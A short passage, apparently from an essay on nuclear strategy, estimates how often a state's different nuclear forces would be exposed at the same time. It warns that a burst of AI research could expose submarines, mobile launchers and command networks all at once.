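Diversity also reduces the time when all of a state's nuclear forces are exposed at once. Suppose a state has three kinds of force, and a rival's discoveries leave each exposed for a total of one year in a decade. If those periods fall independently, any given pair would be exposed together for about five weeks on average, and all three for less than four days. But the periods may not be independent, because a sudden burst of AI research could produce ways to find submarines, follow launchers and get into the command network within the same few months. All three forces could then be exposed together for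 most of a year.
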